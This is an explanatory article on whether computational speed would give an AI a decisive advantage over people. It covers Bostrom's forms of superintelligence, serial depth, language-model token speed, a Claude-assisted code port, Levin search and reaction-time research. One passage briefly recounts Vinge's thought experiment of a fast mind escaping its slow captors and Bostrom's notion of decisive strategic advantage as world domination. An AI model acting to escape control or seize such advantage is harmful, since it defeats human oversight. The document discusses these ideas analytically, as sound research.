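# Would raw computational speed give an AI system a decisive advantage over human thinkers?

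## What does it mean for a machine to think faster?

Speed superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it under that name in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The idea assumes that engineers will one day write programs able to do the intellectual work people do. Because electronic components switch far faster than nerve cells fire, such a program might get through a person's year of thought in a day or an hour. Some writers hold that speed by itself would put people at a hopeless disadvantage, while others reply that it would not help a mind that looks for answers in the wrong places.

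### Bostrom's three forms and Vinge's two

Long before the book, Bostrom (1998), in an *FAQ* he sent to a mailing list, defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. In the book he sorted such intellects into three forms. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the effective altruism community's wiki on the EA Forum, defines the first as an intellect that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A companion entry defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. *Quality superintelligence*, also on the EA Forum, describes the third form as at least as fast as a human mind, though not necessarily faster, and "qualitatively much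 more intelligent".

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

Each form suits different work. A collective does best where its members can split a job into parts and do them at the same time, while a quality superintelligence can finish intellectual tasks that people in practice never finish. Bostrom called this a difference in direct reach. He thought all three had the same indirect reach, since any of them could in time develop the technology to build the others. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, found that an odd conclusion about mere speed. The doubt is fair, because a fast but ordinary mind will stay at its own level however long it runs unless it can design a better mind.

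The distinction between speed and quality predates Bostrom's book. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that merely thinks fast, such as a human-equivalent mind run at a higher clock speed, and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. He admitted that he could not say precisely what the strong kind would be like, but he judged the difference profound, arguing that a dog's mind would gain little from running at very high speed. Bostrom's *FAQ* makes the same distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. His example of the weak kind is an upload, a copy of a person's brain that runs as software. An upload running at a thousand times the speed of the original brain would perceive the world as slower by a factor of a thousand and think a thousand times as many thoughts in a given time.

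Bostrom suspected that the line between faster and qualitatively better thinking might not be clear-cut, and he explained why in a September 1998 reply to another poster. If a strong superintelligence runs on a computable procedure, people could in principle carry out that procedure by hand and, given enough time and resources, reach all the same results. The superintelligence would differ only in being faster. The argument has a gap, though, because people would first need to have the procedure, and working longer or faster would not give it to them. Bostrom added that in practice a superintelligence might have so much processing power, and might use it to find better concepts and rules of thumb so quickly, that "qualitatively superior" would be the least misleading description.

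### The same answer sooner, or more steps by the deadline

Speed is always relative. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that if everything sped up equally there would be no change, because people notice time mostly through things changing relative to each other. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, raised the same puzzle about minds inside a simulated world, which may notice nothing if the whole world accelerates uniformly. He therefore distinguished a "speed explosion", a rapid increase in computational resources, from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. A machine's thinking can only be called fast when measured by a clock outside the machine. Such a clock measures wall-clock time, as opposed to the number of steps the thinker takes.

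The number of steps a program takes equals its speed multiplied by wall-clock time. A program that runs at 1,000 steps a second and needs 10,000 steps to solve a problem answers after ten seconds. If it ran ten times faster, it could take the same 10,000 steps and answer after one second, or work for the full ten seconds and take 100,000 steps. Only the longer run could give a better answer, because stopping at 10,000 steps gives the same answer as before.

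The same answer can be much more valuable if it comes sooner. Sandberg's examples include a Japanese system that detects earthquakes and stops trains before the wave reaches them, and weather forecasts, which are useful if they take hours to compute but useless if they take years. He also notes that beyond a certain speed, the gains become small. People plan car trips on a scale of minutes, so navigation systems were good enough once they could plan one within a minute, and further speed only made them more convenient.

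Airbags are an example of extra computing speed being used to run more steps. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to decide whether to fire. Dedicated electronics could already meet that deadline in the early 1970s. Sandberg says faster processors have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated, although he allows that better sensors may have contributed more.

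More steps help only if the thinker uses them well. A machine that has multiplied 17 by 23 cannot improve on the answer of 391, and a program working from a wrong map will not correct the map by computing for longer. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones, since they may rest on little data. A fast machine can wait for more data, but then it can work only as fast as the data arrive.

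### One fast thinker or ten ordinary ones

A computer can also get more thinking done by working on many things at once. Engineers distinguish this gain in throughput, the total amount of thinking done per second, from a reduction in latency, the time one chain of thought takes from start to finish. A ferry that carries 500 people across a strait in an hour has higher throughput than a two-seat speedboat, but the speedboat has lower latency because it crosses in less time.

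A person who thinks at ten times the normal speed has the same throughput as a team of ten ordinary people, since both do ten hours' worth of ordinary thinking in every hour. If an ordinary person would need ten minutes to find a fact, the fast person would find it in one. *Superintelligence 5*, the source of this half of the example, says that ten people would do only a bit better than one, depending on how much they vary, unless they find some clever way to complement each other. They might find one here. If the fact is in one of ten documents of equal length, each person can search one document, and the team will also finish within a minute.

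Suppose the fast mathematician and the team each have to produce a proof with ten intermediate results. Each result takes an ordinary mathematician a week, and nobody knows what the next one should be until the previous one is finished. The fast mathematician needs a week, but the team needs close to ten, however well its members work together.

The proof has great serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. In Sandberg's example, one person adding up eight numbers makes seven additions in a row. Four people can instead add the numbers in pairs, after which two of them add the four partial sums and one adds the remaining two. They still make seven additions, but the serial depth drops to three. Other tasks can't be divided this way. To trace three bodies moving under each other's gravity, a computer needs their positions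 at one moment before it can work out the next. Sandberg calls serial depth the length of the "critical path". However many processors a computer has, it can't finish a task sooner than the steps on this path allow. A faster processor reduces that time because it completes each step sooner.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) count mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making among the deep, or "inherently serial", problems. They argue that machine learning has overlooked such problems while advancing through massive parallelization.

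A mind running at ten times normal speed can do the work of ten ordinary minds by taking their jobs in turn, but ten ordinary minds cannot match its speed on a problem like the proof. *Superintelligence 5* reaches the same conclusion, while acknowledging that a group brings more diverse knowledge and approaches. It responds that a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times. However, a thinker who has missed an idea for a week may well keep missing it for ten weeks.

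A fast mind also need not cost more to run than several slower minds doing the same total work. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* presents the reasoning of Robin Hanson, an economist who studies a possible future economy of uploads. He argues that running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the computing power but about the same memory, so one mind at ten times normal speed would need the computing power of ten normal-speed minds and the memory of one. In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to speed over a wide range.

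In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) observes that computing power has recently grown by becoming more parallel, so a future machine might have far more of it than a brain and still not think much faster on tasks that do not divide well. Drawing on the computer scientist John Gustafson, he adds that when more processors do not produce an answer sooner, they may let the machine solve a larger problem in more detail.

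### Search, in a tree of seven nodes

Many programs find their answers by search, which means generating possibilities and checking them for a good one. Suppose a navigation program has to find a quick route to a hospital. Two roads leave the starting point, and each soon forks in two.

```
                  start
                /       \
              A           B
            /   \       /   \
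          A1     A2   B1     B2
minutes:  30     28   15     40
```

This tree has seven nodes, each a position or state for the program to examine. The branching factor, the number of options at each step, is two. The figures at the bottom are total driving times, which the program gets only when it reaches the node above them. It chooses where to look first using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how promising a node is. Here the heuristic is the straight-line distance to the hospital, which is 4 kilometres from A and 6 from B.

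Suppose the program has time to examine five nodes before the deadline. It examines the start, A and B, and prefers A because A is closer to the hospital in a straight line. It then examines A1 and A2 and recommends the 28-minute route. It misses the 15-minute route because straight-line distance doesn't account for the river between A and the hospital.

If the machine runs twice as fast, the program can stop after the same five nodes and recommend the same 28-minute route in half the time. If it continues until the old deadline, it has time to examine B1 and B2 and finds the 15-minute route. It could also waste the extra time by examining A1 and A2 again. A better heuristic would have found the 15-minute route at the original speed. A program with the river on its map would have examined B first and reached B1 within its five nodes. In a tree this small, extra speed can fully make up for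 a poor heuristic, but most problems of interest have trees far too large to examine in full.

### What would make an advantage decisive

A decisive advantage is one so large that the other side cannot make it up with its numbers, resources or tools. A pocket calculator beats any clerk at long division, but its advantage isn't decisive because the clerk can buy one. Bostrom's better-known term, decisive strategic advantage, is much more demanding and means a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative to the agent's situation, since a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The weaker notion is relative too, since a machine could hold a decisive advantage over unaided people in one line of work and lose it once they have fast machines of their own.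 Such an advantage can fall far short of world domination.

Those who doubt the value of raw speed argue that a mind with a poor heuristic, or without the concept a problem requires, will examine more of the wrong possibilities if it runs faster. The AI researcher Toby Walsh illustrated this with a fast-thinking dog that still loses at chess to any decent human player. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes his argument among several against an intelligence explosion. Even a mind with good judgement has to wait for information, and Sandberg expects that once computers are fast enough, slow information will delay decisions more than slow computation. On this view, speed would give a machine little advantage over a slower opponent with better judgement.

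People who think speed is a large advantage can still accept that it doesn't replace judgement. They argue that most discoveries and decisions come one after another, so whoever finishes each step sooner also starts the next one sooner, and the lead accumulates. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year, enough to outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. Bostrom's book, in a passage that the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints, considers speedups of up to a factor of a million, at which an upload would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the readers would find a way out within a few years of their own time. A person shut up alone for years might break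 down mentally first. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines that kind of objection using a fictional room in which time runs fast. It concludes that people would get surprisingly little out of the room, but that most of its drawbacks would not apply to an upload or could be eased. A fast mind could also spend part of its extra time improving its own methods, and the two sides disagree most about this possibility.

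## How much faster than people do AI systems think today?

Claims that a machine could think a million times faster than a person usually rest on comparisons between brain cells and computer hardware. Bostrom's book gives neurons a peak rate of about 200 firings a second and a modern microprocessor about two billion clock ticks a second, a ratio of ten million to one. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while light, which can carry signals between processors, is about 2.5 million times faster. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* cites a comparison in which transistors switch about 25 million times faster than neurons. The speed advantage of present AI systems is far smaller than these ratios. A language model may write tens of times faster than a person types, but it can lose much of that lead on a long project.

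### Steps in a brain and steps in a chip

A neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in a second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, though billions of neurons may work on each step. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard drew this conclusion in 1982, and the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) calls it the "hundred-step rule" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

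Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could run a chain of about 100 trillion events, one after another, in a day. A neuron firing a hundred times a second fires about 8.6 million times in a day, which the processor would match in less than a hundredth of a second. Yudkowsky also compares the processor with the longest conversation people could have held by now. A conversation lasting 150,000 years without a break, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks, a hundredth of the processor's daily total.

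But a step in a processor does much less than a step in a brain. A processor's step might be a single multiplication, while billions of neurons can fire in the hundredth of a second that a brain's step takes. In Yudkowsky's round numbers, a person has 100 billion neurons, each with a thousand connections and firing a hundred times a second, which makes 10 million billion signals a second. A processor that handled a billion of these a second, one at a time, would take about 116 days to process one second of brain activity. It would be ten million times slower than the brain in total work, even though it takes serial steps ten million times faster.

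The second count is very rough. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that neurons in the cortex average only a few firings a second. That rate would cut the 116 days to a few. Nobody knows how many of those signals a machine would need to reproduce to think. Still, the clock rate alone is a poor guide to how fast a processor could do a brain's work.

Chip designers make up for the shortfall by building chips that perform many thousands of operations at once, and language models run on such chips. Raising the clock rate would help much less, and heat is the main obstacle to doing so. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber* notes that a processor running at 2 to 4 billion ticks a second could exceed 5 billion with powerful cooling. Yudkowsky observed in 2013 that the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004.

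### Why a language model writes one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average roughly three quarters of a word in English. To produce a token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by stored numbers called weights. A large model may have around a hundred layers, and each needs the output of the one before. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

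A model can read a prompt quickly because all the tokens already exist and each layer can process them together. It can't write an answer this way because each new token depends on the ones before it. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore ordinarily takes a thousand passes through the model, one after another. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is also ordinarily produced one token at a time.

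Most of the time in each pass is spent fetching the weights from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for every token, each weight takes up one byte, and the chip can read 5 trillion bytes a second. Reading the weights once takes 20 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most 50 tokens a second for a single user. The multiplications might take a tenth of a millisecond, and the chip could fetch the next weights while doing them. In 20 milliseconds, a two-gigahertz clock ticks 40 million times and a neuron at its peak rate fires four times. The chip therefore produces fewer tokens a second than the neuron fires at its peak, although each token involves a vast amount of parallel work.

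Engineers can ease the limit in several ways. They can split the weights among several chips, which then read their shares at the same time, or design a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. They can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one pass. None of these methods removes the limit, since the chips have to exchange results as they work through the layers and a wrong prediction wastes the work that follows it.

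### Words per minute

At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 2,250 words a minute. That speed is ordinary for a commercial service, and some services are several times faster.

People are much slower. The New York Times (2024) reports a Finnish analysis of 136 million keystrokes in which 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words a minute, and a small fraction reached 120 or more. Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for narrating an instructional presentation. They put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, or roughly 340 to 540 words a minute at the five bits a word they use for typing.

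| Human activity | Words per minute | Speed of a 50-token-a-second model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 44 |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 19 |
| Narrating | 160 | 14 |
| Reading | 340 to 540 | 4 to 7 |

At 200 tokens a second, the multiples would be four times as large, but still in the tens or low hundreds. They also compare only output speed. A model may write a thousand tokens of reasoning on a question that a person answers at a glance, and a person may think faster than they can type or speak.

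### Do people think faster than they type?

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that people do not think much faster than they type. They measure behaviour in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A typist at 120 words a minute produces ten characters a second, or about 10 bits.

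To find out whether the fingers cause the delay, Zheng and Meister looked at feats that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second, and another who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18. The rates for all the activities Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 to 50 bits a second. By the rule they use for typing, a model writing 2,250 words a minute produces about 190 bits a second.

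The human figure is contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises a published comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who say that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he accepted the argument for conscious tasks. Those tasks matter most when comparing people with a model that writes proofs or programs, though a model that writes quickly may still be far behind a person at physical tasks such as catching a ball.

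The rate also depends on what the researcher counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that it covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, so hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing to a typist's rate. Speech carries about 39 bits a second if one counts sounds and about 13 if one counts words, according to figures in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). Either way, the rate is in the tens of bits a second.

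A more serious weakness of using bits per second to compare minds is that it measures the choices made and ignores the thinking behind them. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves conveys five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A beginner who moves at once conveys far more bits per second despite thinking less. A fairer test would time people and models on the same task.

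### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. As Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the Zig version had 535,496 lines, and the Rust version added over a million lines. The job took 11 days, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising it. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the project about 33 times faster in wall-clock time. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in a good result.

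Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days. In a typical one, a copy of Claude wrote or corrected code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each, or 64 in all.

His figures can be used to roughly separate the effect of each copy's speed from the effect of running many copies. Three engineers working 40 hours a week for 46 weeks would put in about 5,500 hours. Sixty-four copies running continuously for 11 days would put in about 16,900. On that count, each copy did about a third as much per hour as an engineer, and the project finished early because many copies worked on it day and night.

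Each copy may have done more per hour than this split implies. Sumner writes in one place that 64 copies ran throughout and in another that 64 was the peak, and his hourly record of changes to the code shows many hours with almost none. If fewer than 21 copies were at work on average, each got more done per hour than an engineer. The engineers' year is also an estimate, since nobody did the job by hand.

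The token count supports the same conclusion. Before Sumner merged the new code into the project, the copies had written 690 million tokens, an average of about 726 a second. That is about 11 a second for each of the 64 copies, well below the 50 a second of a routine service. The copies had to wait for compilers, tests and an overloaded disk, and sometimes had nothing to do. When they were only translating, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak, or about 80 per active copy if a quarter of them were writing, though none of that code worked yet.

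The job was unusually easy to divide. Bun had 1,448 Zig files to translate, and a later stage began with about 16,000 compiler errors that a program could sort by location and hand out. But the stages had to be done in order, because a program must compile before its tests can run. After the first run of the full automatic tests, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The Linux version then took another day and a half to pass every test, probably in part because the 64 copies had less work to share when only 23 files were failing.

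The copies also had a finished program to imitate and over a million automatic checks to catch their mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how fast they would design something new. Willison (2026) confirmed that the port is real by searching the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his own machine, where he found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun. Sumner reports that the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

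### Long tasks and fast work

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI progress called the "time horizon". A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, whether the model needs ten minutes or two days to finish one. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure the model's speed, although it can look as if it does. Moving the model to chips twice as fast would not change its time horizon unless the tests had a deadline that the slower version missed.

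### What speed costs

Providers commonly charge more per token to serve the same model faster, and give discounts on work that can wait, because they save money by running many conversations together on a chip. Once the chip has fetched a weight from memory, using it for many conversations costs little more than using it for one. But the chip also has to read each conversation's own stored data on every pass, so each added conversation slows the others a little.

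In the earlier example, the chip needed 20 milliseconds to read the weights. Suppose each conversation adds a fifth of a millisecond. The provider can then run the same chip in any of these ways:

| Copies at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Relative cost of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 42 | 833 | 3 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 1 |

A customer who has the chip to themselves gets a copy that runs twice as fast as one of a hundred sharing it, but pays fifty times as much per token. Hanson's rule that a mind's hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed would greatly underestimate this price. More chips would raise the top speed, at further cost. A provider with a fixed number of chips must therefore choose between running a few fast copies and many slow ones. Slow copies are the better buy for translating 1,448 files, while a fast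 copy would be worth paying for on a proof in which each step depends on the last. Sumner's 11 days cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

### Might the first very capable systems be slow?

Some people expect the first AI systems that match or exceed people in general ability to think slowly. Yudkowsky had heard friends argue that the first such system might already take up a large share of the world's computing power, so if it thought slowly, its owners would have no spare hardware to speed it up. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber* considers the same possibility for uploads. Someone might run the first upload as soon as a computer could manage it at all, at far below the speed of the original brain. But fast hardware might exist long before anyone can scan a brain in enough detail, and then the first upload could run fast from the start. Writers call this surplus a hardware overhang.

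Yudkowsky could not rule out a slow start. He replied that such a system would still be fast at some kinds of thinking, such as arithmetic, and that a system with poor algorithms and a lot of hardware would gain the most from better algorithms. He was unsure how much this would matter.

The language models of 2026 fit neither picture well. One engineer could run 64 copies for days, so models capable of skilled programming do not need most of the world's computers. Yet larger models would be slower on the same chips. If the model in the example used a trillion weights for each token instead of 100 billion, its top speed would drop from 50 tokens a second to 5, or about 225 words a minute, which is not much faster than a narrator reads aloud. Yudkowsky expected early AI systems to carry "a huge excess burden of serial difficulty", meaning they would take many more steps in a row than a thought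 requires. If he was right, programmers could speed up a model's thinking without faster chips by finding ways for it to reach the same answer in fewer tokens.

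## Would a limited mind become clever if it were fast enough?

A faster chip brings a program to the same answer sooner, but it is less clear whether enough speed could bring a limited mind to answers it would otherwise never reach. Writers have argued about this since the 1990s using the example of a dog. Vinge doubted that even a thousand years of thinking would give a dog human insight. He also thought that a human mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. At a million times normal speed, those few thousand years would pass in a day or two.

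### Twenty poodles and a Turing machine

In *Genius dogs*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, Bostrom (1997) argued, partly as a joke, that a human brain could become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and that a dog's brain could too.

The argument relies on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads one symbol at a time from a paper tape, then looks up in a table what to write and which way to move. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose table is on its tape. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience could do the same by hand. Bostrom assumed that a Turing machine can compute whatever a brain or a finite superintelligence computes. If so, a sped-up person following the right program could produce everything a superintelligence would.

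Bostrom guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise, since it might need only a description of a neural network's general design and a simple learning rule. But he thought dogs could run the program even if it were long.

Bostrom's recipe starts with twenty poodles. Trainers teach them the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and a paw push as output, which he thought would take a few months. The trainers then upload the dogs' brains to a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet, where the dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape. The tape also carries the instructions, so the dogs need not remember them. Because bored dogs make mistakes, all twenty carry out every step and the most common answer counts. Any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program they run is either the universal intelligence algorithm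 or a simulation of an uploaded human genius.

The voting would work only with fairly reliable dogs. If each dog got one step in a hundred wrong, independently of the others, half or more would get the same step wrong about once in 600 trillion steps. If each got one step in ten wrong, that would happen about once in 140,000 steps, which is far too often for a long program.

The poodles would also need their extra speed. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for every token has to do at least 100 billion multiplications per token. If the poodles did one multiplication per second at normal speed, a single token would take them about 3,200 years, or about 28 hours if they were sped up a million times.

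### Who does the understanding?

The programmer Hal Finney replied that the recipe is circular because it requires a superintelligent program to begin with. Anyone who had that program could run it far more efficiently on a computer than on a pack of dogs, so the interesting question is how hard the program is to create. Bostrom's argument a year later, about people carrying out a superintelligence's procedure by hand, has the same problem.

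Finney wanted to know whether a person whose thinking ran a million times faster would be a superintelligence using only their own reasoning. He had argued on the list in June 1996 that they would not. He said an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. He proposed testing this by giving an average person unlimited time to work on hard problems from the entrance tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores.

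Giving people extra time on a test would be informative but could not settle whether speed would make a limited mind clever. At a thousand times normal speed, a person would have the equivalent of 50 hours for a problem that a test allows three minutes for. An average person might solve many more problems with that much time. But this would not show that they could form new concepts, as Einstein had to, because a test problem usually has a short list of possible answers.

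Yudkowsky objected the same evening that the program in Bostrom's recipe would be intelligent, whoever carried out its steps. The dispute resembles one over the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Searle took the example to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Finney and Yudkowsky thought such a set-up could produce intelligence, but that it would belong to the program rather than to the person or dog running it.

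Yudkowsky developed the point in 2013. He thinks some people probably cannot understand linear algebra at all. If they were immortal and never bored, they could still simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The understanding would then be in the tape, because their own brains would contain no representations suited to linear algebra. An immortal mouse could in principle do the same, but on any timescale of interest it would get less out of its thinking than a person does.

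For someone competing with the people at the tape, it might not matter who understands the results. If the simulated von Neumann proves a theorem, the people at the tape have it. But they would be no better than before at working out what to put on the tape, a step that Bostrom's recipe leaves to somebody else.

The guess that a learning program might be short has held up better than Bostrom's suggestion to combine three particular methods. One of the three, backpropagation, is central to how developers train language models today, and a student can memorise its steps. But it produces a capable model only after a vast amount of computation on a vast amount of text, and dogs following those steps would have to do all that arithmetic too.

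### Could a human mind think about anything thinkable?

An opposing view, which Yudkowsky takes from Greg Egan's 2002 novel *Schild's Ladder*, is that people already have all the generality a mind can have. Under the novel's "General Intelligence Theorem", any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. The novel has human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences, because more generality would bring no benefit. If the theorem were true, an average person might be able to match any other mind, given enough time and memory.

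People seem able to grasp every future technology they can now imagine, but this is only weak evidence for this view, as Yudkowsky says, because nobody could have imagined a technology beyond human understanding. He also points out that a chimpanzee cannot represent the number thirty-seven, however useful it might be. A mind that could rewrite its own source code to give itself suitable concepts for each new problem might be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. He suggests that people may be only one per cent of the way past the threshold of generality, if there is one.

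His example of linear algebra is less convincing. Students who fail at it have had a few months of teaching, not a thousand years. Some might succeed with more time and practice, because people can form new concepts. A dog apparently can't do this nearly as well, so the sped-up dog is a poor model for an AI system that can study, take notes and revise its methods. The dog example shows at most that speed doesn't help a mind that lacks such abilities.

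### Levin search, where speed replaces insight

Sandberg answered Bostrom by separating qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He thought speed would raise only quantitative intelligence, and wrote that an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

But more attempts sometimes produce a better solution. In the small route-finding tree described earlier, a program with a poor heuristic found the best route once it had time to examine every node. Speed can make up for poor judgement if a mind can generate every possibility and recognise a good one.

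Universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973, is the extreme case of this idea. It applies to any problem for which a program can check a proposed answer, and it uses no other information about the problem. It runs every possible program in turn, a little at a time, and checks whatever each one produces.

Programs are strings of bits, and shorter ones get more time. A program of *L* bits receives a share of 1/2<sup>*L*</sup> of all the steps the searcher takes. (The programs are in a code in which none forms the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole.) Suppose one program of length *L* would find the answer and check it in *t* steps. It will have had its *t* steps by the time the searcher has taken about

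2<sup>*L*</sup> × *t*

steps in total, apart from some overhead for switching between programs. Levin's searcher is therefore at most a fixed number of times slower than the best program for the job, however hard the problem becomes. But that fixed number doubles with each extra bit in the program's length.

Suppose the right program needs 1,000 steps and the searcher takes a billion steps a second:

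| Length of the program | Time for the search | Time at a thousand times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 21 bits | 2 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 30 bits | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | 36 years | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years | 36 years |

Running a thousand times faster lets the searcher find programs about ten bits longer in the same time. A millionfold speed-up adds about twenty bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary computer text. A 125-character line of program text is 1,000 bits long, and the number of possible bit strings of that length, 2<sup>1000</sup>, has 302 digits. Even if Bostrom's universal intelligence algorithm fitted on one such line, no physical computer could expect to find it by brute-force search. Search time grows exponentially for planning programs too.

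The formula also gives a way to compare insight with speed. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a mind with useful concepts has, in effect, a better language, in which the right program is shorter. A concept that shortens the program by twenty bits helps the search as much as a millionfold increase in speed. A thinker who used some of its extra time to find such a concept would gain far more than one who only kept trying programs.

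Finney's average person would also need a reliable way to check answers. General relativity explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, and someone trying formulas blindly could test each one against that orbit. But many wrong formulas would also fit, and rejecting them would require further observations.

Natural selection produced people, so a process with no insight can still produce clever things. It had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and unlike Levin's method, it could keep partial successes. Vinge notes that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads.

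### Quick reactions and intelligence tests

Nobody can run a person's brain a thousand times faster. Psychologists can, however, compare people whose reactions differ in speed, and they find that quicker people tend to do better on intelligence tests. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants in total. For reaction times, the correlation with general intelligence was about 0.22 when people had only one signal to respond to and 0.4 when they had to choose among eight responses. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The published figures are negative because a shorter time goes with a higher score.)

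Deary, Der and Ford (2001) found stronger correlations between faster reactions and higher test scores among 900 people who broadly represented the Scottish population. The correlation was 0.31 for simple reactions and 0.49 for a choice among four responses, so differences in reaction time could account statistically for about 10% and 24% of the variation in scores. Everyone tested was 56, so the correlations can't be explained by younger people being both quicker and better at the test.

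Something else might cause both quick reactions and high scores, so these correlations don't show that speeding people up would make them cleverer. Mashburn and colleagues (2023) describe one candidate, the ability to keep one's attention on a task. A person whose attention wanders will respond late to some signals and lose track of hard problems. If that person's brain ran a thousand times faster, their attention might wander a thousand times as often. The stronger correlation for harder choices fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that slow processing is a greater handicap when there is more to process.

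In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested whether greater mental speed makes people more intelligent. They gave people nicotine through the skin in a double-blind experiment, so neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received the drug. In one task, participants memorised a short list and then judged whether a given item had been on it. Nicotine shortened their reaction times and the delay before a brain wave called the P3, which appears after a person notices a relevant event. It had no effect on their intelligence test scores. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the structure of the brain may determine both mental speed and intelligence, which would explain why the two are correlated.

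An older study, *Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994), found the opposite. People scored higher on a difficult test of reasoning about patterns in a session with smoking than in one without. But people know whether they are smoking, and a smoker who has to go without may perform worse than usual. The double-blind experiment avoids the first problem, so its result deserves more weight.

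Giving people a drug still doesn't isolate speed perfectly. ScienceNordic reports an experiment in which people with nicotine in their blood began processing letters sooner and remembered more of them when the letters appeared briefly. When the letters stayed on the screen longer, the same people remembered fewer than they did without nicotine. If nicotine speeds up thinking but reduces how much a person can take in, a benefit from the extra speed might not show in a test score. A drug also changes reaction times only slightly, so such an experiment can't rule out a benefit from a much larger change.

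### Chess players with less time

Chess allows much larger changes, because organisers can alter the time limits. For a given position, having six times as long to think is much like thinking six times as fast.
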